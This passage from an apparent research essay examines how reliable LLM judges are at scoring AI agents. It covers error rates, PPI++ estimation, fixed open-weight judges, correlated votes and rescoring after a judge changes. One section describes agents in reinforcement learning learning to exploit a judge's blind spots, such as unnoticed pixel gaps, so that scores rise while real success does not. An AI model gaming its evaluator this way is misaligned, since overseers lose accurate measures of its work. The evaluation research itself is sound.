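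Comparisons between agents can be wrong even when the same judge scores both. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested judges on two models' answers to exam questions. For biology, one judge's value of 1 − FR − FA was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, where it could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Using a single pair of error rates for both models favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Designers therefore need human labels for each agent, at least until they have shown that the error rates are similar.

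The error bars should include the uncertainty in FR and FA. In an example from Lee and colleagues with FR = 10%, FA = 30% and a measured score of 30%, about 200 human-labelled cases are enough to determine p to within 5 points either way, if the number of judged runs is very large. For hard tasks, most of the labels should go to failed runs, because uncertainty in FA affects the result far more than uncertainty in FR. The Universal Verifier's 1% false acceptance rate is based on about 59 failures. By Lee and colleagues' formula, an estimate of p = 5% that used this rate would be uncertain by about 6 points either way, so p could be zero.

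Fiedler finds that another method, PPI++, works better when the judge is weak. It starts with the success rate people give a sample of the agent's runs. It then takes the judge's success rate on all the runs, subtracts its rate on the sample, and adds a fraction λ of the difference. Suppose people accept 12 percent of the sample, and the judge accepts 20 percent of the sample and 24 percent of all runs. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 12 + 0.5 × (24 − 20) = 14 percent. A poor judge gets a small λ, so it has little effect on the estimate. But people have to label a sample of runs for each agent.

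### Keeping the judge fixed

The simplest way to prevent unannounced changes is to use an open-weight judge, a model that anyone can download and keep. *A Large-Scale Benchmark for Interactive Visual Intelligence* (Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2026) does this in PlaySuite, which tests agents on 5,734 video games. The judge is Qwen3.5-9B, run at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. It processes one frame per second and reports whether certain events occurred, such as a higher score or a completed level. A fixed rule converts these reports into one of five levels of progress.

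On 60 videos, the judge was within one level of a person's rating in 90.4 percent of comparisons, while two people were within one level of each other in 93.0 percent. Agreement within one level is a lenient test on a five-level scale. A fixed judge also repeats the same errors. PlaySuite's judge receives frames of at most 512 by 288 pixels, which is enough to show a victory screen, but a small gap in the Joplin drawing would not be visible.

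Researchers are less likely to repeat evaluations or rescore old runs when judging takes a lot of money or computing. A small local judge needs little of either. Varghese and colleagues judged about 277 videos per hour on one graphics processor, so judging one video for each game would take about 21 hours of processor time. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, by contrast, 1,802 judge calls cost more than twice as much as converting the files they judged. Rescoring Fara-7B's 594 WebVoyager runs with the Universal Verifier would take nearly 39,000 model requests, at about 65 per run.

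Majority votes reduce random variation but not mistakes that the judge makes every time. Three independent judges that are each right 85 percent of the time would reach the right majority verdict 94 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues measured how strongly errors correlated when the same judge voted repeatedly, where 1 means the votes are always right or wrong together. The correlation was 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and over 0.94 for Qwen3 models. At a correlation of 0.68, their formula gives three votes an accuracy of only 85.5 percent. Mixing different models also helped less than it would have if their errors were independent.

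### Keeping the runs and rescoring them

Later researchers can judge a benchmark's runs again if it publishes the screenshots, the actions and, for property tests, the saved state. On a live website this record may be the only evidence left, because the page will have changed. The judge's full replies are useful too. When Yang and colleagues ran debates between judges, the software recorded a first verdict it couldn't read as a vote for answer A. They hadn't saved the replies, so they couldn't tell how much of the apparent effect of debating came from this rule.

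Zhang and Yang recommend testing the old and new versions of a judge on a fixed set of examples whenever the judge changes, which takes about 200 calls. If the new judge scores most of the examples the same as each other, the benchmark shouldn't use it. If it ranks them differently from the old judge, the benchmark should rescore its old results or keep the old judge. If all the scores have only shifted up or down, a correction may be enough. Zhang and Yang chose their thresholds after seeing some of the data and tested them on text, so a benchmark for agents would need to set its own.

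A fixed set needs human labels or programmed checks to show which judge is right. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) argues that a leaderboard that relies entirely on model judges has no independent standard for detecting changes in those judges. VenusBench-Mobile could use drawings with known coordinates as that standard.

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that judges trained on strong models' answers were about as accurate on weaker models' answers as judges trained on weaker models' answers. This suggests that a newer judge can rescore old runs, though the study didn't test judges on agents' screenshots.

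### When verdicts also train the agent

Developers also use verdicts to choose training examples. Ishmam and Marino, for instance, kept only the runs that their judge accepted and trained smaller agents to imitate them. False acceptances do lasting harm here because the new agent learns from failed runs. In the earlier example with a 5 percent success rate, failures would make up about a fifth of the training runs with the strict judge and 92 percent with the lenient one. False rejections discard good examples, possibly including unusual but correct solutions.

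In reinforcement learning the problem can grow during training, because the agent learns to do whatever the judge accepts. If a judge regularly overlooks a 10-pixel gap between a corner and the circle, training doesn't teach the agent to close it. Drawings with such gaps become more common, and the false acceptance rate rises above the one measured before training. The agent's score can then rise even if p doesn't. Random errors are less harmful, because the agent can't learn to produce them.

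A benchmark that uses the same judge as the training process can't detect this. Its designers need new human labels for the trained agent's runs and a different check for the final score, preferably one that doesn't share the judge's mistakes.

### What would settle the question

The most direct test would be to have successive judges score the same runs and see whether the agents' ranking stays the same. Rosset and colleagues did this on a small scale, with only two agents of very different ability. A fuller study would test about ten agents, some of similar ability, on the same few hundred tasks. The judges would be models that a benchmark might have used in successive years.

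Each judge would score every run several times, so that the researchers could tell a real change in the agents' ranking from ordinary variation. People would label a sample of runs from every agent to check whether a judge's error rates differ between agents, since such differences can reverse a ranking. Some tasks should also have a reliable property test, to provide a ranking that doesn't depend on any model.

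If updating the judge reordered only agents with overlapping error bars, the benchmark's ranking would still be meaningful, although the scores would need correction. If the update reordered clearly separated agents, only scores from the same version of the judge would be comparable, and the benchmark's maintainers would have to rescore every agent on the leaderboard after each update.
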